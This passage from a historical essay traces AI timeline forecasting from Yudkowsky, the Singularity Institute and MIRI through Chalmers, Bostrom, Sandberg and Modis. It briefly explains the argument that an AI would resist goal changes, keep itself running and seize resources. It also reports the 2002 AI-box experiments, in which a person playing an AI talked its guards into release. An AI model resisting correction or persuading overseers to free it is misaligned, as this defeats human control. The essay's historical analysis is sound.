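The second claim depends on differences between brains and computers. Unlike a brain, which has to fit inside a skull, a program can run on a warehouse full of machines. Signals in a computer travel at close to the speed of light, while nerve signals reach roughly 100 metres a second at best. Copying a program takes minutes, whereas training another human expert takes decades. A program can also test changes on copies of itself and keep the ones that work. Muehlhauser and Salamon conclude that AI is unlikely to stay near the human level for long after reaching it.

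The third claim is that almost any goal would give such a machine reasons to keep running, protect the goal from change, acquire resources and become more capable, because all of these help it succeed. An AI that doesn't value people could therefore harm them without hating them, by taking resources they need. Someone has to work out how to give a machine acceptable aims before the intelligence explosion begins, and nobody knows how long that work will take either. The activists therefore consider which comes first more important than when either happens.

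The second step is the weakest. Speed and copying make an AI more productive, but that doesn't show that its improvements would pass the chain-reaction threshold an explosion needs. In a long exchange in 2008, the economist Robin Hanson pressed Yudkowsky on how fast an AI would improve itself. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) republished the exchange as a book. Hanson expected progress to come from many small innovations spread across the economy, so that no single project would get far ahead of the others. Yudkowsky thought one AI could do so by rewriting itself. The disagreement matters for timelines as well as safety, because forecasters can follow the trend if AI improves gradually, as Hanson expected, but can learn little from it about when a threshold will come if Yudkowsky is right.

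### Yudkowsky's early dates

Yudkowsky was not this cautious at first. He was seventeen when he put *Staring into the Singularity* online in November 1996. In *Sites*, the message announcing the essay, Yudkowsky (1996) promised an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

The essay opens with the chain of ever shorter doublings that Yudkowsky later called half-serious. In a passage quoted in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005), he combined then-current computing speeds, the doubling time and an estimate of the brain's processing power to arrive at 2021, adding, "But personally, I'd like to do it sooner." Kurzweil used the same method and inputs, but his date for human-level AI was 2029, eight years later.

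In September 1999 someone on a mailing list asked Yudkowsky where another of his dates, 2020, came from. He answered that AI researchers would need that long "if I'm not running things", and that he would like to have it done by 2005. *The next 100 months* (1999), a mailing-list message he wrote a month later, describes his hopes in more detail. In it, the institute borrows the world's spare computing power on 8 January 2008 and switches on an AI. The AI begins to rewrite itself at 9 a.m. and takes over a small basement laboratory an hour later, and by 2 p.m. the singularity has reached the whole planet. Yudkowsky considered it an advantage that there would be "no time to panic".

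Yudkowsky distinguished these hopes from forecasts. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) calls 2010 a target but "not the most likely date". He chose it because he expected molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that assemble things atom by atom, to lead quickly to weapons that could kill everyone. He thought a superhuman AI could prevent that, but only if it came first.

To see which technologies could arrive first, Yudkowsky estimated when each would arrive at the current rate of progress if none of the others had come before it. He put nanotechnology at about 2010, AI at 2020 and uploading, the transfer of a human mind into a computer, at 2040. Uploading would have to come thirty years early to precede nanotechnology, which he considered basically impossible. AI had to come only ten years early, and software was easier to speed up with money and programmers. The target for AI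 was therefore 2010, and preferably 2005.

The plan uses forecasts to guide action, which Yudkowsky illustrates with two hypothetical choices. The first gives a 30 percent chance of nanotechnological war and a 50 percent chance of the singularity, while the second gives 20 and 45 percent. If the war is valued at −1 and the singularity at +1, the first choice is worth 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 and the second 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25, so the second is better although it makes the singularity less likely. The first is better only if the singularity's benefit is more than twice the war's harm. Yudkowsky admitted that in practice he never did this arithmetic and relied on rough magnitudes.

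In a 2001 version of *Staring into the Singularity*, Yudkowsky again insisted that he did not "project" a date. His target was 2005, which he thought he had a reasonable chance of meeting if someone gave him $100 million a year. The institute wanted to finish around 2008.

The target rested on confident forecasts, which are fairer to judge as predictions than the target itself. Yudkowsky gave nanotechnology a 95 percent chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020 at the current rate, with an even chance by 2012, and then moved the midpoint to 2010 or earlier after reports of new breakthroughs. By the end of 2020 nobody had built machines of the kind he feared. In the same document he recommended expressing beliefs "in curves and probabilities, not scalars and certainties". He was already using the form of forecast that the moderates would later prefer to Kurzweil's single years, but his curve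 was much too narrow.

### From speed to safety

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000 to speed up the development of AI. *The Plan to Singularity* had estimated that the project would need about $100,000 to start and $300,000 to keep going for three years, and had envisioned an industry of programmers improving a shared AI. Within weeks of the founding, Yudkowsky declared much of the plan obsolete. He now thought that a small private team could write a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a human at first but able to redesign itself.

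The institute's tax filings for 2000 to 2006 give its mission as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The word "Friendly" understates the change of direction. In the plan, Yudkowsky had written that people could not "afford to be picky, at all" about the kind of singularity they got. He doubted that it mattered whether a fully developed mind had begun as a human baby or as a program. Between 2000 and 2003 he concluded that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. High intelligence would make it good at achieving its goals, but its designers would have to make sure those goals were right.

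The institute's work changed accordingly. In June 2001 it published *Creating Friendly AI*, a long study of how an AI could keep its original goals while rewriting itself. In 2003 it cancelled Flare, a programming language for AI development it had launched two years earlier. The 2004 paper *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* proposed that an AI should aim for what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly.

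Yudkowsky also tried to show that locking up a dangerous AI would not be enough. In two experiments in 2002, he played an AI trying to talk its human guard into releasing it, and *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that both guards gave in. Two trials are weak evidence of how a laboratory's staff would behave, but they count against the assumption that keeping an AI in a box is obviously safe, since a clever person typing was enough to persuade both guards.

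The turn to safety also removed the reason for having a target date. The project had needed a year to beat when it was racing against nanotechnology, but now every year that superintelligence was delayed gave it more time to solve the hard problem of making it safe. Yudkowsky later asked readers to treat anything he had written in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, and said he did not share that person's opinions.

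### Reasons for naming no year

Yudkowsky made his fullest case against predicting dates for AGI in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a series of imaginary conversations published in December 2021. The first is with the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose 1988 book projected human-level AI for around 2010. Yudkowsky objects that the future is famously hard to predict. The imagined Moravec complains that this objection would defeat any forecast, and Yudkowsky agrees, saying that people seem unable to predict the future more than two or three years ahead.

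That objection is not specific to AI, but the essay also makes one that is. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Nobody would conclude that human-level AI must appear once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers use power so differently. Yudkowsky thinks the same is true of calculations per second. A machine might need far more of them than a brain, or far fewer, depending on methods nobody has discovered yet. If so, the year computers match the brain's speed has no particular connection with the year they match its intelligence.

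The argument counts against his own date of 2021 as much as against Kurzweil's date of 2029. It is overstated, because electrical power is a worse guide than computing power. The history of neural networks suggests that a forecaster who tracked computing power would have learned something. Although the comparison with watts shows that hardware parity doesn't fix a date, hardware may still be relevant to predicting one.

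Yudkowsky has another reason for not turning his intuitions about timing into probabilities. In the 2021 essay he says he fears the numbers would be less sensible than the intuitions. He concedes that his behaviour appears to imply a median well before 2050, which is a reluctant forecast and not far from the years he criticises.

Others at the institute examined forecasts of specific dates more systematically. Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI*, a joint paper from the institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives theoretical reasons to expect people to be bad at predicting when AI will arrive, and finds evidence of this in a collection of 95 predictions.

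Some readers think that Yudkowsky stopped giving dates without changing the habit of thought that produced them. Ben Garfinkel, who had read many of the old mailing lists, argues in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that "some dramatic and confident belief" about technology has guided Yudkowsky at each stage of his career. Garfinkel doesn't accept that the nanotechnology forecast was merely a youthful mistake, because few people of about twenty decide that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade and then found an organisation to stop it. He adds that Yudkowsky's present warnings about AI have much the same structure. But Garfinkel admits that he picked the first examples that came to mind, which may be a biased sample.

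One reply under the post defends Yudkowsky by arguing that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground, and that people with spotless records have mostly made no large claims. This is a good reason to take Yudkowsky's arguments seriously, since he recognised early that an AI's aims would matter. But it doesn't justify adopting his probabilities, because someone can be the first to notice a danger and still misjudge how likely or how soon it is.

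### A shared conference and a sold name

Tyler Emerson became the institute's executive director in 2004. The institute was small and little known until February 2005, when it moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area. The investor Peter Thiel matched up to $100,000 in donations that winter. In 2006 Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Thiel started the Singularity Summit at Stanford University, and the institute held one every year until 2012.

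The Summit brought the institute attention by featuring speakers who mostly did not share its concerns. Speakers at the first Summit included the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the environmental writer Bill McKibben. Joshua Fox, a supporter of the institute, wrote in *The Singularity Wars*, shortly after the Summit changed hands, that it was "always off-topic". Speakers talked about whatever advanced technology interested them, and someone from the institute only occasionally discussed the intelligence explosion. Well-known guests nevertheless made the institute look serious by agreeing to appear.

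Kurzweil was the most regular guest at the Summits, appearing on the speaker lists for all seven, while Yudkowsky appears on only five. He also sat on the institute's board from about 2007 to 2010. In the discussion below *The Singularity Wars*, a commenter who had seen the minutes gives a second-hand account that Emerson and Kurzweil had misunderstood each other, and that Kurzweil didn't know he was a director for most of this time. Another commenter thinks Kurzweil attended at most one board meeting. Neither account suggests that he helped run the institute.

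Singularity University, founded in 2008, made the differences public when its founders announced it in early 2009. Two organisations in the same region now had "Singularity" in their names, one offering courses on fast-moving technology and the other focused on the risk of human extinction. Michael Anissimov, whom the institute had appointed as advocacy director in 2004, responded with a blog post that separated the three schools of thought and argued that the word had lost any useful meaning. He placed himself with the event-horizon and intelligence-explosion schools. For them, he wrote, it made no difference whether technology was speeding up, slowing down or standing still, because superintelligence would transform the world in any case. He dismissed other technologies as "just decoration" unless they helped to create superintelligence, whether friendly or unfriendly.

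Futurismic's *The three schools of Singularitarianism* reported the post as part of a schism. It said several thinkers were suddenly trying to distance themselves from Kurzweil's showmanship, which it compared to that of the circus promoter P. T. Barnum, so that people would take their less sensational ideas seriously. It expected heated debate in the coming months. However, it quoted only Anissimov, and those quotes were about ideas rather than showmanship. Anissimov complained, reasonably, that criticism of Kurzweil's curves was being applied to people who didn't use them.

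Later events fit Fox's account better. Fox jokes that one might have expected the two organisations to fight over the name like rival sects, but says "there were no Singularity Wars". Kurzweil kept speaking at the Summit for four years after the supposed schism began. In December 2012 the institute sold the Summit, its name and its web domain to Singularity University, and in January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Fox says he heard confusion from outsiders but no squabbling, although he wrote as a supporter of one side. He also thought the university's teaching had little to do with the singularity, even in Kurzweil's sense, but a commenter pointed out that the university would surely dispute this.

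The intellectual split predated 2009, since Yudkowsky had published his three schools in 2007. The two organizations avoided a feud because each had something the other wanted. The university wanted the brand and a conference that suited it, while the institute wanted money and fewer distractions. One donor commented under *The Singularity Wars* that it had been bizarre for the institute to give stage time to people who didn't agree with its views. The institute had already spun off its training in clear thinking as the Center for Applied Rationality in 2012. After the renaming, it gave up most of its public events and concentrated on mathematical research into safe AI.

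The sale also affected how the public understood the dispute, because the sellers had rejected dates and the word "singularity" was now associated mostly with people who gave them. Critics of "the singularity" therefore tend to attack Kurzweil's curves, and their criticism often has little bearing on the argument that Muehlhauser and Salamon published in the institute's last year under its old name.

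### Objections from allies

The career of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel shows how loosely the two camps were defined. Goertzel served as the institute's director of research and spoke at four Summits in a row, from 2007 to 2010. He also came close to giving a date, arguing in a 2006 talk that people could reach a positive singularity in ten years "if we really, really try". Like Yudkowsky's date of 2010, this was a claim about what a determined effort could achieve. Such claims are difficult to test, because their author can attribute a missed date to a lack of effort.

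In October 2010 Goertzel published a blog post against what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", the view that anyone who builds advanced AI without first proving it safe will very probably end the human race. He could find no rigorous argument for this anywhere in the institute's writings, so he reconstructed one from conversations and then objected to its steps:

- The institute held that a mind drawn at random from all possible minds would almost certainly be indifferent to people. Goertzel replied that engineers don't draw minds at random. They would build and teach an AI among humans, and it might well pick up human values in the process.
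- The institute held that human values are fragile, so that an AI with approximately the right ones would soon diverge into something terrible. Goertzel pointed out that human values have changed a great deal over history without losing all their worth.
- The institute feared a sudden explosion that nobody could stop. Goertzel thought this possible, but very unlikely before an AI had plainly reached the level of a highly intelligent human, and he expected the approach to that level to be gradual.

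*Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore, 2011), an essay Goertzel co-wrote a few months later, calls Good's original vision of an intelligence explosion "quite plausible". Goertzel disagreed with the institute about how people would learn to make AI safe. He expected them to learn by experimenting with early, fairly weak systems, as engineers usually do. The institute feared that lessons from weak systems would fail when applied to strong ones, and that there would be no second attempt. Goertzel's objection weakens the claim that disaster is nearly certain, but it gives less reassurance about the remaining risk, because it depends on progress toward strong systems being slow enough for people to learn along the way.

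In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, an outsider to the movement, explained on the forum LessWrong why he would not recommend the Singularity Institute. He had co-founded GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good with a donation. He had three main objections to the institute's ideas. First, he thought an AI that maximised a formal definition of "friendliness" would be extremely dangerous, because any mistake in the definition could be fatal. The institute might therefore cause the disaster it feared by succeeding on its own terms. Second, he thought it had neglected the difference between an agent, which acts on the world to reach a goal, and a tool, which calculates an answer and shows it to the user. Google Maps, for example, finds the best route but doesn't drive the car. Third, the institute's scenario required many separate things to be true at once, which he thought highly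 unlikely.

He also doubted the organisation, which claimed unusual skill in reasoning but had few impressive achievements or endorsements to support the claim. He saw little connection between its activities and its enormous goal.

The institute replied in two parts. Yudkowsky argued that if someone asked a superhuman tool for a plan to cure a disease, the plan might be too complicated for any human to check. The user would have to trust that the tool had left out plans with terrible side effects. To do that, the tool would need an accurate model of what people care about, which was the problem the institute was working on. This argument works against a tool that plans on a grand scale, but much less well against modest tools whose output people can verify, and Karnofsky had mostly meant those. Muehlhauser answered for the organisation, and was more candid. He accepted much of the criticism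 of its past management and listed improvements under way.

Garfinkel notes that Karnofsky later went from being fairly dismissive of AI risk to taking it seriously, and then wrote an analysis of why he had been dismissive. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that he went on to lead, gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, $3.75 million in 2017, about $2.1 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020. These grants show that he had come to think the problem worth working on, but not that he had accepted MIRI's estimate of how likely disaster was. Nor had his early refusal shown that the institute was wrong.

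### MIRI without a date

MIRI has since become more pessimistic. In January 2024 it announced that it had shifted its priorities toward policy and public communication. It had concluded that human extinction is the most likely result if AI development continues as it is. It now calls for an international agreement to stop progress toward smarter-than-human AI until researchers understand such systems much better and can protect them from misuse. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made the case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

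The book's title is a conditional prediction with no date. Yudkowsky and Soares separate easy calls about the future from hard ones. Anyone can predict that an ice cube in hot water will melt, but nobody can predict where each of its molecules will end up. They consider the outcome of building superintelligence with present methods an easy call and its timing a hard one. The distinction is sound in general, since forecasters often know how a process will end without knowing when. But Goertzel disputed that extinction is an easy call, and the difficulty of predicting dates does not settle that disagreement.

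MIRI's programme still depends partly on timing. Stopping AI research worldwide would require great sacrifices, and few governments would make them now if they were sure that superintelligence was a century away. The case for an immediate halt therefore requires a serious chance that superintelligence will arrive soon, though it doesn't require predicting the year. MIRI argues that governments have to reach an agreement before anyone builds superintelligence, and that they can't count on knowing when it is close.

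## Academics who replaced dates with probabilities

David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher known for his work on consciousness, first came across the word "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website in 1997. He spoke at the Singularity Summit in 2009 and turned the talk into an article for the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) regretted that academics had left such an important idea to internet forums and popular books. He wanted to state the argument precisely enough that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which step was wrong. He also widened the argument's time frame from decades to centuries.

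### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far above that person as that person is above a mouse. (A report of one of his talks, on the website of the think tank IEET, complains that he refused to define these terms, but the article defines all three.) The argument has three premises:

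1. People will create AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

Chalmers concludes that superintelligence will arrive before too long. In his argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Every step holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build them. Chalmers kept the definition narrow because the conclusion would be nearly trivial if "defeater" covered everything that could prevent a singularity. A natural limit on intelligence, for example, isn't a defeater, so the argument fails if there is such a limit close to the human level.

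Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, which is all he means by intelligence here. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the argument from evolution. Even if intelligence evolves on almost no planets, anyone who asks about it must live on one where it did, so its appearance on Earth is weak evidence of how hard it is to produce. Chalmers accepted that this raised doubts and relied mainly on the argument from brain simulation.

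The second premise depends on how people first create AI. If they use a method they can easily improve, such as a learning algorithm, better versions should soon produce AI+. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Simulating a brain has the same drawback, because a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. Brain simulation therefore gives the second premise little direct support, though it is the route that best supports the first. Chalmers answers that simulated brains could run on fast hardware and help researchers find a method they can improve.

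The third premise is Good's intelligence explosion, in which each machine designs a more intelligent successor. It depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 and then 2.5, the total gain never reaches 22 percent. Chalmers finds proportionality plausible because small differences between designers can lead to large differences in what they design, citing Alan Turing and the computer as an example. But one example from human history can't show that the pattern would last for 49 generations of machines. Thorstad later rejected the intelligence explosion in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022)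 because he considered its growth assumptions scientifically implausible.

Some researchers deny that intelligence is a single quantity, so Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence. Suppose that good programmers can create programs that are even better programmers. Programming ability will then explode, along with any ability that depends on it. Scientific ability may well depend on programming ability, but it is less clear that wisdom or happiness does.

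Chalmers thinks that if an intelligence explosion doesn't happen, the most likely reason is a lack of motivation. People might ban the research, or machines might see no benefit in creating successors. When he discussed a ban with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government wouldn't impose one, for fear that another country would get there first.

### Why Chalmers allowed centuries

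Chalmers thought that software was holding AI back more than hardware, and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He therefore distrusted dates based on hardware trends, and he believed most neuroscientists would call Kurzweil's timetable for copying the brain too optimistic. He would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, by 2040, but he gave it a probability of more than one half by 2100.

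In a reply also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers explained how he had arrived at an estimate of centuries. He expected researchers to be able to simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well by 2100. He allowed a second century for the rest of the brain's structure and a third century for the body and its surroundings, and he called these estimates "seat-of-the-pants".

Chalmers was answering 26 commentaries on his article. By his count, about fifteen supported the idea of a singularity or discussed it sympathetically, three were mildly sceptical and seven rejected it. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander objected that existing AI was very far from the human level. Chalmers replied that this might count against forecasts of years or even decades, but hardly against forecasts of centuries. Robin Hanson objected that the conclusion was too weak to matter. IQ scores were already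 rising by three points a decade, and Hanson thought this rise and cultural progress would lead to superintelligence anyway. Chalmers calculated that three points a decade comes to 90 points in 300 years, which is enough for AI+ at best.

The long time scale thus protects the argument from Aleksander's objection but leaves it open to Hanson's. A forecast of "within centuries" is hard to refute, but it gives people little help in deciding what to do this decade. Chalmers based only a modest proposal on it. He wrote that even a 1 percent chance of a singularity in the next century would justify having about a hundred people think hard about it now.

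### Bostrom's change of method

Bostrom began with the kind of forecast that Chalmers distrusted. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, he had joined the transhumanists, who expect technology to change human beings radically, in the 1990s. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, gave two estimates of the brain's computing power. Multiplying neurons, connections and signals, as the Extropian FAQ did, gave about 10¹⁷ operations per second. Hans Moravec's estimate, based on the computing needed to imitate the retina, was 10¹⁴. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10¹². If speeds doubled every twelve to eighteen months, supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. Kurzweil's later estimates for the brain fell between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷.

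Bostrom relied on neuroscience for the software, as Kurzweil later would. Experiments suggested that much of the cortex can learn almost any task. When researchers rerouted visual signals to the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, for example, that cortex became sensitive to visual features. If a brain acquires most of its abilities by learning, researchers need to copy only a few learning rules and a starting structure. Bostrom's "wild guess" was that they would know enough to do this in about fifteen years, by 2012. He concluded that there was a case for expecting superintelligence in the first third of the twenty-first century.

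Bostrom was more cautious than Kurzweil about trends and thought Moore's law had little predictive value beyond fifteen years. But *When Machines Outsmart Humans* still predicted "with a rather high degree of confidence" that hardware would match the brain. By 2005 a supercomputer had passed Moravec's estimate, and Bostrom noted in a postscript that no dramatic breakthrough in AI seemed to have occurred, although the 1998 essay had allowed up to ten more years before AI researchers could use such machines. In a 2008 postscript, he explained that he had only outlined the case for an early date and had never denied the case against it. He put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 below 50 percent.

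In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) no longer based the forecast on hardware and dropped the word "singularity". He writes that the word has many unrelated meanings and an "almost millenarian" aura of technological utopia, most of which has nothing to do with his argument. He also thinks the case for taking superintelligence seriously doesn't need growth curves. He cites Hanson's estimate that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years in farming societies and every 6.3 years in industrial ones. He mentions that another jump of similar size would make it double about every two weeks, but he puts little weight on this possibility.

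Past forecasts gave Bostrom another reason for caution. Early forecasters often expected human-level machines in about twenty years, and the expected date has receded by one year every year. Bostrom thinks twenty years suits forecasters because it is soon enough to attract attention but leaves time for unknown breakthroughs, and the forecaster's career may be over by then. His own 1998 essay is open to the same criticism, since it put brain-like hardware and the neuroscience needed for the software within about 25 years.

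Bostrom relied on surveys of experts rather than a trend. Their combined median estimate was a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2040. He warned that the samples were small and perhaps unrepresentative. He thought the experts assigned too little probability to late dates, and that the chance of human-level AI not existing by 2075, or even 2100, was higher than 10 percent. He concluded only that it had a "fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by mid-century and might come considerably sooner or much later. Fisher and Severini report his conclusion as "likely" by mid-century, which is stronger than his wording.

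Replacing hardware calculations with expert surveys made the forecasts harder to check. Anyone can check and correct the inputs of a hardware calculation, but a survey collects the experts' conclusions without their reasons. It shows how unsure they are, which a single trend line can't do, but not what would change their minds.

Avoiding the word "singularity" did not satisfy every critic. In *Review of Superintelligence* (2016), the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence argues that the book's back story is still the singularity, which he calls "a new religion for the areligious". He thinks real progress comes from a slow exchange between research, development and practical use.

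### Sandberg's nine singularities

Anders Sandberg worked under Bostrom at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, but he kept using the word "singularity". *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of the term.

| Meaning | What happens |
|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster. |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of more technology. |
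| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems make themselves smarter still. |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Minds smarter than people appear, at whatever pace. |
| Prediction horizon | People can no longer foresee what comes next. |
| Phase transition | A new form of organisation takes over, as when posthumans succeed humans. |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings rewards and instability until there is a crisis. |
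| Inflexion point | Growth along an S-curve stops speeding up and begins to slow down. |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress becomes infinite within a finite time. |

Few people, if any, believe in the last. The list also shows that a singularity doesn't require acceleration. Machine intelligence could rise steadily from far below the human level, and people would notice little until it crossed the narrow range between ordinary people and geniuses, when it would seem to leap past them.

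Many of the models Sandberg reviews describe growth, and one equation covers the main possibilities. Let *X* be the stock of knowledge, and suppose that

d*X*/d*t* = *gX*^φ.

The exponent φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps people to produce more. When φ is 1, growth is exponential and knowledge never becomes infinite. When φ is above 1, knowledge becomes infinite after 1/(*r*(φ − 1)) years, where *r* is the current growth rate. If knowledge now grows by 2 percent a year, that takes 50 years for a φ of 2 and 500 years for a φ of 1.1. Even a model with the right form gives no useful date unless someone can measure φ very accurately. Sandberg treats the infinity, as physicists do, as a sign that the model has stopped applying.

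In Kurzweil's model, spending on computers grows independently of knowledge. Sandberg asks why, since knowledge could make the economy richer and so increase this spending. Any feedback of this kind would produce an infinite value at a finite date, so Kurzweil's reasoning seems to lead to a more extreme result than the double exponential he adopted.

Some models don't give calendar dates. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff proposed one in 1985 in which AIs join the community of computer scientists once they are about as capable as people, and a larger community improves computers faster. In Sandberg's examples, runaway growth takes between about 5 and 22 years from the arrival of near-human AI, depending on how much people spend on AI, but the model can't predict when near-human AI will arrive.

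Some of the models give calendar dates, but for different events, so averaging them would be meaningless. One analysis of the history of physics fits an S-curve centred on 1925, which would mean that the singularity in physics is already over. Another author's series of "mindsteps", or fundamental shifts in human thinking, converges on 2053, but he derived the date from only five data points. A study of economic crises gives a date of about 2080, and one of Hanson's models suggests a move to much faster economic growth near 2150.

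Separating the models also helps show what evidence bears on each. Data about past growth can test a claim about a process already under way. Sandberg thinks such data probably can't support or refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon, which depend on minds that don't exist yet. The accuracy of Kurzweil's charts therefore doesn't affect Chalmers's argument either way.

### Essays with printed rebuttals

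Before *Superintelligence*, the subject appeared mostly in conference papers and edited volumes, as Miles Brundage notes in *Superintelligence review*. Few people worked on it. *The Singularity Overview and Framework* (2012) mentions several researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, some of them part-time, and a new centre at Cambridge. The academic discussion also overlapped with the movement it examined. In 2013, Sandberg republished the catalogue, as *An overview of models of technological singularity*, in an anthology of transhumanist writing co-edited by Max More, the co-founder of *Extropy*. Chalmers's *The singularity* reached further into philosophy, and the Australian National University's research portal lists 427 citations of it.

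The computer scientist Amnon Eden organised conference sessions on the singularity in Barcelona in 2009 and Munich in 2010. He and three co-editors invited prominent researchers with opposing views to write essays for a book, and asked known critics to write a short rebuttal to follow each one. Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012) introduced the collection, *Singularity Hypotheses*, which has parts on machine superintelligence, its risks, enhanced humans and criticism of the whole idea. One critic, the physicist Eric Chaisson, accepted that change accelerates and that superintelligence may emerge, but denied that this would be a break in history. He argued that it would matter no more on a cosmic scale than earlier steps towards complexity.

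Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, complained that many critics attacked the legitimacy of the debate and ignored the arguments. Some dismissed it as the "Rapture of the Nerds", and an American think tank called Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking "fear-mongering luddites". Others were really criticising films about malicious robots, whereas the researchers Eden had in mind worried about indifferent machines. He also blamed some of the confusion on the word "singularity", which can mean either that machines surpass people or that people merge with machines and surpass their present selves.

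Eden was right that a film plot is no objection to Chalmers's premises, but he was less careful about dates. He credited Turing with expecting machines to match average human intelligence by 2050, although Turing looked only about fifty years ahead in his 1950 paper. He also claimed that experts largely agree about when human-level AI will arrive, but Bostrom had written that their opinions "vary wildly". When describing what scientists had been examining, he used Kurzweil's date for the singularity, "by around 2045".

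### Strong and weak believers

Fisher and Severini call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists". Strong transformationalists treat the transformation as inevitable, and weak ones treat it as likely. Fisher and Severini count Kurzweil, Vinge and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who has called the coming future "unstoppable", among the strong ones. Bostrom is their example of a weak one. In 2009 he said that the arrival of "posthumanity" depended on whether technological development continues and whether superintelligence is feasible, and he considered both probable but not certain.

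Vinge doesn't fit the strong category well. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) called the singularity "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome" for the near future, which makes it probable but allows for a catastrophe. In the same talk he kept to his original range of 2005 to 2030. He made a moderate claim about whether the singularity would happen and a bold one about when, and a single scale from strong to weak can't show both.

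Fisher and Severini also suspect that the weak believers never gave up the strong believers' assumptions. If many of the experts in Bostrom's surveys already believed in the singularity, their answers may have brought exponential trends into his forecast. This is a fair worry about the surveys, but it doesn't apply to Chalmers. Fisher and Severini say that anyone who expects AGI soon has to assume that technology will keep growing exponentially, but Chalmers's first premise allows centuries for AI to arrive, so steady progress could be enough.

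Chalmers also disagreed with Kurzweil about the date itself, not only about how confident to be. Kurzweil's date of 2029 falls within the three decades in which Chalmers would have been surprised to see human-level AI, and adding a margin of a few years would not have reconciled them. They disagreed about the evidence too, since Chalmers didn't think cheaper computing brought the right algorithms much closer. Chalmers thought people might decide not to build such machines, whereas Kurzweil expected that a ban would only drive the work underground.

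Bostrom was closer to Kurzweil. His probability of less than 50 percent for superintelligence by 2033 is compatible with Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI in 2029 and a singularity in 2045. By 2014 Bostrom leaned toward a later date for human-level AI than the survey median of 2040, but he still thought an early arrival possible. He was more radical than Kurzweil about what would happen next. Kurzweil leaves sixteen years between human-level AI and the singularity and expects people to merge with their machines. Bostrom compares progress in AI to a train that will probably "swoosh right by" the human level without stopping. He expected superintelligence to follow sooner than the surveyed experts did, and he gave higher probabilities to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

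## Sceptics who doubt the trend behind the dates

Chalmers and Bostrom set growth curves aside because they thought the curves were little help in predicting dates. Other critics argued that growth would slow, or that nothing dramatic would follow if it didn't. Kurzweil had used data from one of the first of these critics.

### Where an exponential curve bends

Kurzweil based his chart of ever shorter gaps between milestones on lists of major events in cosmic history that Theodore Modis, a physicist and business forecaster, had collected for two articles in 2002 and 2003. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) disputed the claim that the lists were fifteen independent sources. He had collected fourteen. One had reached him without dates, which he added himself, another consisted of his own guesses, and the other twelve had influenced both the dates and the guesses. Kurzweil's fifteenth list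 was the average of thirteen of the others. This lack of independence undermines the chart as evidence for a cosmic law, though the predicted dates of 2029 and 2045 do not depend on the chart.

Modis's main objection was that nothing in nature grows exponentially for long. Rabbits in a fenced field, or sales of a new product, grow in proportion both to what is already there and to the room that remains. If *p* is the fraction of the ceiling reached so far, then

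d*p*/d*t* = α*p*(1 − *p*).

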